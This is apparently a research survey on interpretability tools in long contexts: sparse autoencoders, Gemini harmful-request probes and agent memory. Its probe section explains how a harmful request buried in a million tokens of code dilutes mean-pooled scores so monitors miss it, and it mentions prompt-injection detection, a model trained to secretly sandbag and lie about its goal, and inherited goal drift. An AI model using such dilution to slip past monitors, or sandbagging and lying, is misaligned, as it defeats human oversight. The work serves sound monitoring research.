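The dictionaries still missed some information available from earlier text. When Luo and colleagues added a weighted copy of earlier feature values to the reconstruction, the error fell, but not when those values came from unrelated documents. The independence assumption therefore increases reconstruction error, but only to a limited extent.

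### Too few features for a smooth surface

Lubana and colleagues also make a geometric argument. Suppose that activations near some point lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, and that the dictionary may use only K features at a time. As long as the same K features are active, every possible reconstruction has the form

ĥ = f₁·D₁ + f₂·D₂ + … + f_K·D_K + d

where D₁ to D_K are the directions of those features. Changing the amounts f₁ to f_K moves ĥ around a flat region with at most K dimensions. If m is greater than K, this region can't cover even a small patch of the surface. The error can stay low only if different parts of the patch use different features.

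Suppose that activations fill a quarter of a plane, at any angle from 0° to 90°, so m = 2. The dictionary has ten features, spaced every 10° from 0° to 90°, but K = 1. An activation of length 1 at 14° gets the 10° feature, and one at 16° gets the 20° feature. The two activations are only 0.035 apart but share no feature.

No activation in this example is more than 5° from a feature, so the squared error never exceeds 0.8% of the activation's squared length. The dictionary reconstructs activations very accurately, but someone reading its feature descriptions would find ten separate concepts where the model has two quantities that vary continuously. With K = 2, the features at 0° and 90° would describe every activation exactly, without any switching.

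The main text of the paper states the theorem for K ≤ m, but the proof covers only K < m. There are exceptions when K = m. For example, one feature is enough for activations that all lie along a straight line. If the surface is curved, the features must still change over longer distances.

A long context could conceivably push real activations past the budget, since Llama Scope uses about 50 features per token and the dictionaries of Luo and colleagues use about 20. However, the theorem depends on the dimension of the surface around a single activation, while the measurements describe the spread of activations across texts. The two can differ, as in the example with k perpendicular directions, where the spread has k dimensions but one feature per token is enough. The growth with position is therefore compatible with the argument but doesn't confirm it.

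### A false assumption and a changed meaning

Someone estimating the average rainfall in July may treat the days as independent, even though rainy days come in runs. This false assumption could make the estimate look more certain than it is, but an entry of "rain" in the records still means that it rained.

The same distinction applies to features. A feature's meaning changes if it starts to activate on different content, for example if a "chemistry" feature becomes active on recipes late in a conversation. The independence assumption is about how a feature's activity at one token relates to its activity at others, so disproving it doesn't show that any feature's meaning has changed.

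Lubana and colleagues mostly tested whole lists of features. They had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with sudden changes of event, then measured how similar the feature lists were between tokens from the same event and between tokens from different events. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, the similarity was low in both cases. The lists grouped tokens mainly by word, so the "and"s were close to each other wherever they appeared in a story. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the model can work out the right reading, but the ordinary feature lists grouped the words according to the misleading one.

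The researchers also separated the parts of the activations that change slowly over a text from those that change quickly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, ordinary feature lists scored 0.54 with the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part.

These results are a good reason not to rely on an ordinary dictionary to summarize the situation in a text. Its features emphasize the current word, so a researcher could easily overlook the topic or the current event. But a feature that is active on every "and" has, if anything, a very stable meaning.

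To check whether a feature's meaning changes over a long text, a researcher could collect passages that activate it around token 100 and around token 100,000, then see whether the same description fits both sets. Lubana and colleagues couldn't do this because most of their stories were shorter than 150 tokens.

### Reconstruction on longer texts

Dictionaries can still reconstruct activations in contexts longer than those they were trained on, though with more error. In 2024, He et al. tested the Llama Scope dictionaries, which they had trained on excerpts of 1,024 tokens, on 166 documents from a benchmark of long texts, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features was 55 instead of 50. The error had levelled off by the end of the 8,192 tokens.

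(The number could rise because He and colleagues replaced the "keep K" rule after training. A feature now counts as active if it exceeds a threshold, which lets the total vary from token to token.)

That is a small deterioration for texts eight times as long as the excerpts. Part of it may not be due to length, since the long documents came from a different source than the training data. The rise from 50 to 55 also suggests that activations become denser only slowly, if at all. But 8,192 tokens is less than 1% of a million-token context window, and the curve may not stay flat at greater lengths.

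Most of the change may happen much earlier. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, plotted the reconstruction error by position. They generally evaluated these dictionaries on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on which part of the network the dictionary described:

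| Dictionary for | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs | keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP outputs | peaks around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the MLP curve differs because much of the MLP's computation, such as recognizing short word sequences, needs little context. They also replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions worsened at each position, but the results were too noisy to show a clear trend.

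The Llama Scope results suggest that dictionaries don't necessarily fail as soon as a text is longer than their training excerpts. But neither study tests whether the features keep their meaning. The reconstruction error depends only on h and ĥ, not on the labels people give the features. If a long context exactly swaps the activations of true and false answers, a dictionary with one feature for each activation reconstructs them as well as before. A reversal like the one Lampinen and colleagues found for factuality could therefore make two feature descriptions false without changing the reconstruction error.

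The example with ten features in a quarter-plane also shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations nearly perfectly while dividing them in a way that has little to do with the model's own concepts.

### When one direction dominates the score

Reconstruction scores have a further weakness. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens, often at the very start of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The reported error is then

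total error = w · (error along that direction) + (1 − w) · (error in all other directions)

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. If that direction accounts for 99% of the variance (w = 0.99) and the dictionary misses 20% of the variance in all other directions, the total error is 0.2%, and the dictionary explains 99.8% of the variance. The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen-2.5-7B similarly explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

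This could also distort comparisons between short and long texts. If the massive activations are at the first token, they make up a smaller share of a longer text. Suppose that w therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.9, while the error in the other directions stays at 20%. The total error rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, although the dictionary works as well as before.

The results for Llama Scope and Gemma Scope seem safe. Delisle and Tan found that, for these two collections, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5% larger than the total error. This is probably because of how special tokens were handled. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, and He and colleagues had excluded the start-of-text marker from training. Gemma Scope 2, a later collection, did worse, with a median ratio of 2.1 between the two errors.

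Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions, then trained the same kind of dictionary again from a different random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. There are many ways to build the dominant direction out of several features, and each run finds a different one. Removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

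Delisle and Tan trained their own dictionaries on passages of at most 128 tokens, so their results don't show how massive activations behave in long contexts. Their warning about scores still applies there, because it follows from the formula.

### Separating what the context explains

If earlier text accounts for so much of an activation, a dictionary could treat that part separately. Lubana and colleagues do this with a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis. (In the abstract of the conference version, Lubana and colleagues call it "Temporal SAE", which is also the name of a different method by Bhalla and colleagues.) It writes each activation as

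h = p + n

where p is a predictable part and n is a novel part. To compute p, the method turns the earlier activations into lists of feature values, compares each list with the current activation, and forms a weighted average of the lists, much as attention does in the model itself. The dictionary converts this average into p. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes whatever remains. For example, if the current activation is (3, 1) and the context yields p = (3, 0), the encoder only has to describe (0, 1).

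The method applies the sparsity rule only to the novel part, so it assumes independence across tokens only for that part. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this assumption may be wrong.

The reconstructions were about as good as those of ordinary dictionaries, and on web text both explained 79% of the variance. The predictable part was far better at capturing context, with a similarity of 0.75 to the slow part of the activations. It also distinguished the events in the stories, the speakers in a chat and the correct reading of sentences like "The old man the boat". On word grids like those Park and colleagues designed, editing the predictable part moved the model's predictions to the right neighbours for four of the nine words, while editing ordinary feature lists didn't work for any.

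The main disadvantage is that the predictable part isn't sparse. In Gemma, about 2,000 features contribute to it, and the researchers show readable feature descriptions only for the novel part. The method therefore isolates the contextual information but doesn't break it into a few readable features, as a dictionary is meant to. Training can also go wrong because the two parts compete to account for the activation. In Llama, the novel part often dominated until the researchers changed its sparsity rule, and in a layer near the end of the model, the predictable part never came to dominate.

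The method also requires a large extra attention module, which Luo and colleagues put at about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The tests used short texts, with at most 500 tokens for the word grids and 350 for the chats.

### Features with a memory

Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2025, are much simpler. The researcher reserves some features for high-level content and adds a loss term that favours similar values of these features at neighbouring tokens. The other features can still vary with individual words.

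Training a Temporal SAE requires deciding in advance how many features should change slowly. When Luo and colleagues trained one for Gemma 2 with 20% of the features reserved for this, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 73% for a standard SAE. A quarter of the Temporal SAE's features were never active, and the reserved features did not clearly persist longer than the others. Luo and colleagues have a competing method, so their comparison may not show Temporal SAEs at their best.

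Luo and colleagues' own method, the Persistent SAE, learns how long each feature should last. At each token t, the encoder produces a sparse value a(t) for the feature, as usual. The dictionary then reconstructs the activation from a running state s(t):

s(t) = r·s(t − 1) + (1 − r)·a(t)

Training sets the retention r separately for each feature. If r is 0, the state is just the current value, as in an ordinary dictionary. If r is 0.9 and the feature is active once with a value of 10, the state rises to 1, then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Ten tokens after the activation, it is about 0.35. Training raises r for a feature if carrying its state forward improves later reconstructions.

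Most features depended on only a short stretch of earlier text. These were easy to describe and often responded to particular letters or grammatical patterns. The slowest 1% tended to reflect broad subjects and were harder to describe from individual passages. Automated descriptions of slow features in Gemma scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast ones. Overall reconstruction was about as good as with standard dictionaries, and the method added only one number per feature.

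Luo and colleagues joined exam questions on different subjects into single texts and tested whether probes could identify the current subject. A probe that used the slowest-changing features did almost as well as one that used features selected using the subject labels. This is useful because training the dictionary did not require subject labels.

They also tried the method on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. They ran records of an agent's work through Gemma 2, trained probes at the end of the untrusted text to detect whether it contained an attack, and applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary dictionaries gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy later fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. All the attacks in the records had failed,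 so the probes could not detect them from malicious actions by the agent.

It is doubtful that this works for very long contexts. Luo and colleagues trained the dictionary on sequences of 256 tokens and capped r at 0.999. Even at the cap, a state loses half its value every 693 tokens, and less than a ten-thousandth is left after 10,000 tokens. A feature can stay high for longer only if later tokens keep activating it. That may happen, because the model's own activations also contain information about earlier text, but then the feature stays high mainly because of those activations rather than the running state.

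The running state also makes features harder to interpret. A high feature value in a Persistent SAE may reflect something that was present a hundred tokens ago, whereas in an ordinary dictionary it describes the current activation.

### One list of features for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that high-level features often become active at scattered places in a text, which makes smoothness across neighbouring tokens a poor guide to them. They instead average the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or one reply from the model) and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the averages.

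Averaging activations across tokens removes most of what is specific to single words and keeps what many tokens have in common. If three tokens have activations (2, 5), (2, −4) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0). The first entry could represent the topic and the second the individual words.

Der and colleagues trained their dictionaries on activations that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct produced while processing LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chat models. One was a nested dictionary meant to do both jobs, with half of its features reserved for averages. To compare the dictionaries, the researchers had Claude write a structured summary of each turn. A language model then judged which dictionary's feature descriptions covered the summary better. In a separate test, that model had to use the descriptions to pick the right turn from ten candidates.

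| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens | Coverage comparisons won | Right turn picked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 | 31.5% | 70.6% |

(The last two columns use the better of two ways of combining an ordinary or nested dictionary's features across tokens.)

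The turn-averaged dictionary describes turns more completely, but its error on individual tokens is 1.799, which is worse than the error of 1 that a reconstruction of all zeros would get. The ordinary dictionary is better at identifying a turn because it picks up distinctive details. Some of the turn-averaged dictionary's advantage in coverage could come from the labels, since a language model wrote its feature descriptions after reading whole turns, and the summaries are also about whole turns.

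Der and colleagues hand-picked an example to illustrate what averaging can add. A model had wrongly written that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for wrong answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary dictionary's active features were only for digits and calculation.

They also applied the dictionaries to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average turn in training and much longer than the texts in the other tests. For a research paper on computer graphics, the turn-averaged features included computer graphics, deep learning and academic writing, while the ordinary dictionary missed computer graphics. They also included "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which seems a bit off. A few examples like this are encouraging, but they only show that the descriptions often fit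 a document's general subject.

Averaging over turns also makes it practical to trace how features influence each other. In an attribution graph, each node is an active feature, and each link is an estimate of how strongly that feature affects another feature or the output. For four layers and a total of 250 tokens across ten turns, an ordinary dictionary produces about 128,000 nodes, while a turn-averaged one produces about 5,000.

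Der and colleagues checked the estimated links by changing one feature and measuring the effect on another. The estimates agreed with the measured effects for every type of dictionary, though somewhat less closely for turn averages. The agreement also weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six. A decline over so few turns suggests caution about using the estimated links to explain a response at the end of a very long conversation.

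An average also hides changes within a turn. If a reply first refuses a request and then complies, activation along a refusal direction could be strongly positive in one half and strongly negative in the other, and average to zero. When an agent writes thousands of tokens in one turn, the average might hide what a researcher is looking for. The method allows averaging over shorter spans, which would help, but researchers would have to decide where to divide the text.

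### Many dictionaries instead of one

All of these methods use the same dictionary in every context. In March 2026, Javidnia proposed replacing it with many local dictionaries. The geometric argument somewhat supports this idea, because a small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. A few features chosen for that patch could describe it without constant switching, even if no small set of features works for the whole surface.

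Local dictionaries might also handle a concept whose direction depends on context. If a long role-play reverses the factuality direction, one dictionary could describe ordinary questions and another the role-play, each with correct labels. But this requires a method that reliably selects the right dictionary for each activation. If the representations of true and false answers swap exactly, the activation alone isn't enough to determine which dictionary applies.

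It would also be hard to tell whether features in two local dictionaries represent the same concept. Delisle and Tan found that dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starts shared only 44 to 68% of their features. If half the features in a second dictionary trained on long conversations are new, the random start alone could explain the difference. To show that the context has changed which features a dictionary finds, the difference would have to be clearly larger than a baseline measured by repeatedly training dictionaries on the same short texts.

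## Probes trained on short prompts and used on long ones

Sparse autoencoders are mostly research tools, but at least one company already runs probes on its users' prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest ones, trained on short prompts, missed nearly every harmful request in very long prompts. Most of this failure comes from how the probes combine the scores of a million tokens into one decision, rather than from a change in how the model represents harmful content in a long context.

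### Misses in million-token prompts

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts (the harmful ones had fewer than 10,000 tokens). To make long test prompts, they had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request and filled most of the context window with that code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful long prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

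A linear probe scores every token, but a developer needs one decision per prompt. Pooling combines the token scores into a single number, which the developer compares with a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on short prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

| Pooling rule | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
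|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens (linear probe) | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Highest 10-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Highest running average (linear probe) | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Highest token for each of 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
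| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Highest token per head, trained with attention weights | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |

(A head is one of several sets of learned weights within a probe. All the probes except the two linear ones pass each activation through a small MLP before scoring it.)

Adding long prompts to the training data made the attention probe work, but at 22 times the training cost. The activations for so many tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

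The probe that pools over short windows missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had 436 long harmful prompts available after removing overlaps with the training data, so the gap between 3.03% and 1.34% amounts to about seven prompts at most. They singled out the windowed probe after comparing several designs on the test data, which may make its miss rate look slightly too low.

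### How an average dilutes a request

Suppose that a harmful request is 200 tokens long and that a probe gives each of these tokens a score of +10, while every other token in the prompt scores −1. If there are 1,800 other tokens, the mean is

(200·10 − 1,800) / 2,000 = 0.1

which is just above a threshold of 0. If there are 999,800 other tokens, the mean is

(200·10 − 999,800) / 1,000,000 = −0.998

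The probe now misses the request, although all 200 tokens still score +10 and no token's representation has changed.

Lowering the threshold would help little here, although it would correct a uniform shift in scores. A harmless prompt of the same length would average −1, and the difference of 0.002 is probably much smaller than the ordinary variation between collections of code.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this by giving some tokens more weight. For a single head, the pooled score is

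(e^a₁·s₁ + e^a₂·s₂ + …) / (e^a₁ + e^a₂ + …)

where s is a token's score and a, which the probe also computes from the activation, determines its weight. If a is 3 for the request and 0 for everything else, each token of the request counts about 20 times as much as any other token. In the 2,000-token prompt, the request then gets 69% of the total weight, and the pooled score is a comfortable 6.6. In the million-token prompt it gets 0.4%, and the score is −0.96.

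For the request to get half the weight in the longer prompt, each of its tokens would have to count about 5,000 times as much as each of the others, which requires a to be about 8.5. Training pushes a that high only when the data includes long prompts, which would explain why the same design worked so much better after the more expensive training.

### How a maximum collects false alarms

A million low scores can't pull down a maximum, so a probe that uses the highest token score is safe from dilution. But every additional token is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in a million tokens is

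1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

In a text of 1,000 tokens it is only 0.1%, so a developer who tested the probe on short prompts would think it excellent.

The last four rows of the table follow this pattern, with false-alarm rates of 0.3% to 1.88% on short prompts and 7.76% to 82.14% on long ones. Kramár and colleagues built the harmless long prompts around coding requests from the short test set, so the main difference is the added code. The probe with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it also flagged four out of five harmless long prompts.

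Assuming that false alarms are independent overstates their rate on long, real texts. Under this assumption, if the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on them would imply a rate of 95% at a million tokens, but the 10-head probe's rate was 7.76%. Nearby tokens have similar activations, so false alarms presumably cluster, with many in a few texts and none in most.

A probe's false-alarm rate on short prompts is also a poor guide to its rate on long ones. The running-average probe and the 20-head probe both had rates of about 1% on short prompts, but 13.55% and 82.14%, respectively, on long ones. The 20-head probe adds up 20 maxima, which can come from 20 unrelated places in the code. Each maximum tends to rise as the text gets longer, so their sum may exceed the threshold even if no single passage looks suspicious.

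Higher thresholds considerably reduce false alarms on long prompts. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks only a fifth as much weight, which led to higher thresholds. The 20-head probe then had a false-alarm rate of 23.40% on long prompts. The probe in the last row had a rate of 3.82% instead of 43.97%, while its misses on long prompts rose only from 0 to 2.16%. On short prompts, however, it missed 24.13% of attacks instead of 8.35%.

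Pooling over windows is a compromise between the average and the maximum. The probe takes a weighted average of the scores in every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. If the weights were equal, a stray token at +5 among tokens at −1 would give its window an average of only −0.4, while a window inside the harmful request would average +10, however long the prompt is. Noise can still produce a high average in one of the many windows, but only if several high scores fall close together or one score is extreme.

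### Evidence against the pooling rule

The last row of the table also provides the most direct evidence that pooling caused the misses. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe with attention weights, like the one in the second row, and switched to maxima only for the test. Under the original thresholds, the switch reduced misses on long prompts from 87.88% to 0. Many of those detections may have been luck, given the 43.97% rate of false alarms. But under the stricter thresholds, misses fell from 92.21% to 2.16% with only 3.82% false alarms. The model and its activations were the same in both cases. (The researchers picked the best of 100 training runs for each rule separately, so the learned weights may have differed somewhat.)

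The position of the requests supports the same conclusion. When a request comes at the start of a prompt, the code after it can't affect the request's activations. If a probe detects such a request on its own but misses it when a million tokens follow, the pooling rule must be responsible.

Kramár and colleagues don't break down their results by position, but if the three positions were equally common, the attention probe missed at least 64% of the requests at the start. Missing every request in the other two positions would account for only 66.7 of the 87.88 percentage points. The remaining 21.2 points would have to come from the start, which would hold a third of all requests. For the mean-pooled probe, the same calculation gives at least 97%.

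None of this shows that the representations stayed the same. A request at the end of the prompt follows hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, which could well have changed its activations. The windowed probe still found nearly all of the requests, so any change can't have been drastic in most cases. But the probe needs only one window to score above the threshold, so it would still have detected a request if the code had reduced its scores from +10 to +2.

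The long prompts also contained different harmful requests from the short ones, so the two columns of misses aren't directly comparable. These experiments therefore show that pooling failed, but they can't isolate a change in representation.

Other detectors also do worse on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues gave language models written instructions to classify each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three they tried, missed 11.37% of attacks in short prompts and 55.41% in long ones. It had no added pooling rule, so the model itself must have failed to find the request or to recognize it among so much code.

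The larger models missed slightly fewer harmful requests in long prompts than in short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% in short prompts and 6.06% in long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. The requests in the long prompts may have been a little easier. The probes read Flash's activations, and Flash can evidently still detect harmful requests in a very long context, at least when it is instructed to look for them.

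### The same passage with and without a prefix

To measure a change in representation, researchers should leave pooling out altogether. They could run the model on a passage twice, once alone and once after a long prefix, and apply the same frozen probe at every token of the passage. For token i, the change in score is

Δᵢ = w·(hᵢ with the prefix − hᵢ without it)

The researchers need both harmful and harmless passages. If all scores shift together, the probe needs only a new threshold, but a smaller or reversed gap between the two kinds of passage is a more serious problem. The researchers should also refit a probe on some of the prefixed passages. Jayabahu recommends reporting one frozen direction alongside refitted probes before attributing any difference between them to the representation.

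The choice of prefix matters too. Adarsh and colleagues found that adding context generally moved the activations of true and false statements further apart, and that relevant text usually had a larger effect than random text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a test on a model trained to secretly underperform at maths. When the context included one earlier exchange in which the model did this, a probe's AUROC for detecting the model's later lies about its goal rose from 63% to 93%. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers need prefixes unrelated to the passage.

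No 2026 study seems to have published this token-by-token comparison for very long prefixes. Perhaps the closest is *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026), in which the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 labeled online comments as threats, insults and so on. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, without pooling. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 to 0.83 under the original instructions. When the researchers changed the context to improve the model's performance, for example by optimizing the instructions, the same probe scored 0.16 to 0.73 without retraining. Retraining it brought the scores back to 0.74 to 0.80.

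As a control, the researchers added padding of the same length that wasn't meant to help with the task. This also made the frozen probe less accurate, which is evidence that extra context can change activations in ways that affect a probe. Part of the lost accuracy may be easy to recover by changing the threshold, because the padding moved the activations for all comments partly in the same direction, and a shared movement v adds the same amount, w·v, to every score. The shared movement accounted for 95% of the total (measured by squared length) at layer 6 but only 48% at layer 18, so a new threshold might recover nearly all the lost accuracy in early layers but much less in later ones.

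These contexts were also short compared with the ones in Google's tests. An optimized instruction that Aleksandrov and colleagues examined had about 1,850 tokens.

Probes can also do worse on a model's longer answers, even when they don't pool over the whole text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Each name or date gets the highest score among its own tokens, so the rest of the answer can't dilute it. On long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on short trivia answers were still about 0.10 AUROC worse than probes trained on long answers, and more short training data didn't close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 worse than those trained on short ones.

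The task changed along with the length, so this result doesn't establish that the representation changed. The trivia questions had one answer each, whereas the prompts for long answers asked for as many specific details as possible. A probe trained on trivia may have learned too little about invented citations. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences between the two kinds of data.

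If a long prefix alters activations, better pooling may not fully compensate. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines a much smaller disturbance, ordinary typos. A typo strongly changes the activation at the affected token, and the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Combining scores from several positions kept the loss of accuracy to half a percentage point or less when the disturbance was local. But probes lost about 3.8 points when it was spread over the text, even with attention-based or maximum-based pooling. A long prefix can affect every token that follows, so it is probably more like the spread-out disturbance.

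### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Frozen probes sometimes work on unfamiliar prompts. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested whether probes can detect a model's errors in recalling word pairs. Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The probe uses the activation at the end of the question to predict the correct action word, and it is often right even when the model answers incorrectly.

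Disagreement between the probe and the model therefore suggests that the model's answer may be wrong. The researchers scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the two disagreed. When the probe is 90% confident in a word, the score is 0.9 if the model gave that word and −0.9 if it gave a different one. The researchers then checked whether this score separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence does.

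They froze the probes for six models and changed the prompts in three ways: new words in the pairs, new distracting text, and a new amount of interference. Under each change, the score still beat the model's confidence for all six models, by an average of 0.100 AUROC, compared with 0.120 on the original kind of prompt. When they combined two changes, the advantage disappeared in one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, where it had been smallest originally.

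The probe's advantage over the model's confidence is relative, so it could persist even if both detectors became worse. The prompts were also short and artificial. But the result is evidence against the idea that any change of context makes a frozen probe useless. Ravulapalli and colleagues always knew which token to read, a benefit that a developer looking for cyberattacks lacks.

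## Agent memory that carries context between sessions

A long prefix can disturb a probe's readings only while it is in the context, so closing a chat used to undo the conversation's effects on a model's activations. But agent memory brings part of an old conversation into a new one. The weights stay the same, but a session may now start from a context that no researcher has tested. Several studies have found that stored or accumulated text changes what models say and do, but very few have examined the activations.

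### From a conversation to a stored note

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied a typical example, the open-source system mem0, in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). If a user mentions having moved to Lisbon, mem0 uses a language model to extract a short note, "User lives in Lisbon", and compare it with the most similar stored notes. The model then adds the new note, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing. If the store contains "User lives in Porto", the model should update that note.

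Weeks later, the user asks for a restaurant. A search program converts the question into a vector, finds the five notes with the closest vectors and inserts their text into the prompt. The model then answers:

output = F(S, R(q, M), q)

Here F is the function that the frozen model computes, S the developer's instructions, q the user's question, M the store and R(q, M) the notes that the search retrieves. After the conversation, the system updates the store:

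M ← U(M, conversation)

The first formula is f_C(x) again, with the retrieved notes included in C. Retrieval (R) depends on the question (q), so the model can receive different notes for two questions in the same session. Testing a probe on one question therefore doesn't test it on the other's context.

Some systems skip the search and keep a profile or summary in the context for every question. *Keep It InMind* (2026) writes this as a = LLM(q, s), where a is the answer, q is the question, and s is the stored state, which the model receives before the question. Many products combine this design with search.

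Mistakes in managing the memory store can persist across sessions. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the smallest Qwen3 model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Later sessions then lack the fact, and nothing in their prompts shows that it is missing.

An agent's memory can also hold vectors instead of text. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps a small matrix for each user and converts it into "soft prompts", vectors that enter the model in place of token embeddings. The system is weak at remembering facts. Other systems save the key and value vectors that attention computed for an earlier text, or store steering vectors and add them to activations later. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) supports using steering vectors for skills and text for facts. All of these stored vectors can change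 a model's activations without changing its weights, but people can't read them as they would read text.

### What a note can bring back

Any reversal of the factuality direction during a chat about chakras ends when the chat does. But if the memory system saves "The user regards the assistant as an awakened being", the next chat starts with that note in its context. It is unclear whether this one sentence is enough to bring back the reversal, because directions that depend on the model's role may reverse only when the context includes the whole conversation that established the role.

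There is some evidence that shortening a history doesn't remove its effects. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far models drifted from their usual assistant persona in long coding sessions, where software sometimes replaced the earlier part of a session with a summary. Across 169 replacements, the drift score changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin that the researchers chose in advance to count as no change.

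The amount of memory can matter as well as its content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often answers left out information the user needed for a decision. Giving a Gemini model a long memory that didn't include the preference being studied raised that rate from 0.16 to 0.40.

### Behaviour after a long history

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after they had debated, read or done research. For a question x and accumulated context c, they compared the answers from p(y | x, ∅) with those from p(y | x, c), where ∅ means no accumulated context. The debates and attempts at persuasion were about moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading and research concerned politics. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed:

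| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Actions changed too. After debates, GPT-5 chose an action that implied a different position in 40.6% of cases.

Some of this may be ordinary variation between answers. The 1.7% for GPT-5 after research suggests this variation is small on political questions, but the debates used questions on which different models tended to disagree, and a model's answers may vary more on those. The context also built up within a single run, without passing through a memory store.

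A model can also pick up a goal from a history that another model produced. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift from the goal as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5·(A − B)/T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B the money in stocks that go against it, and T the total budget. A portfolio with 70 in the first kind and 30 in the second has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5·0.4 = 0.3.

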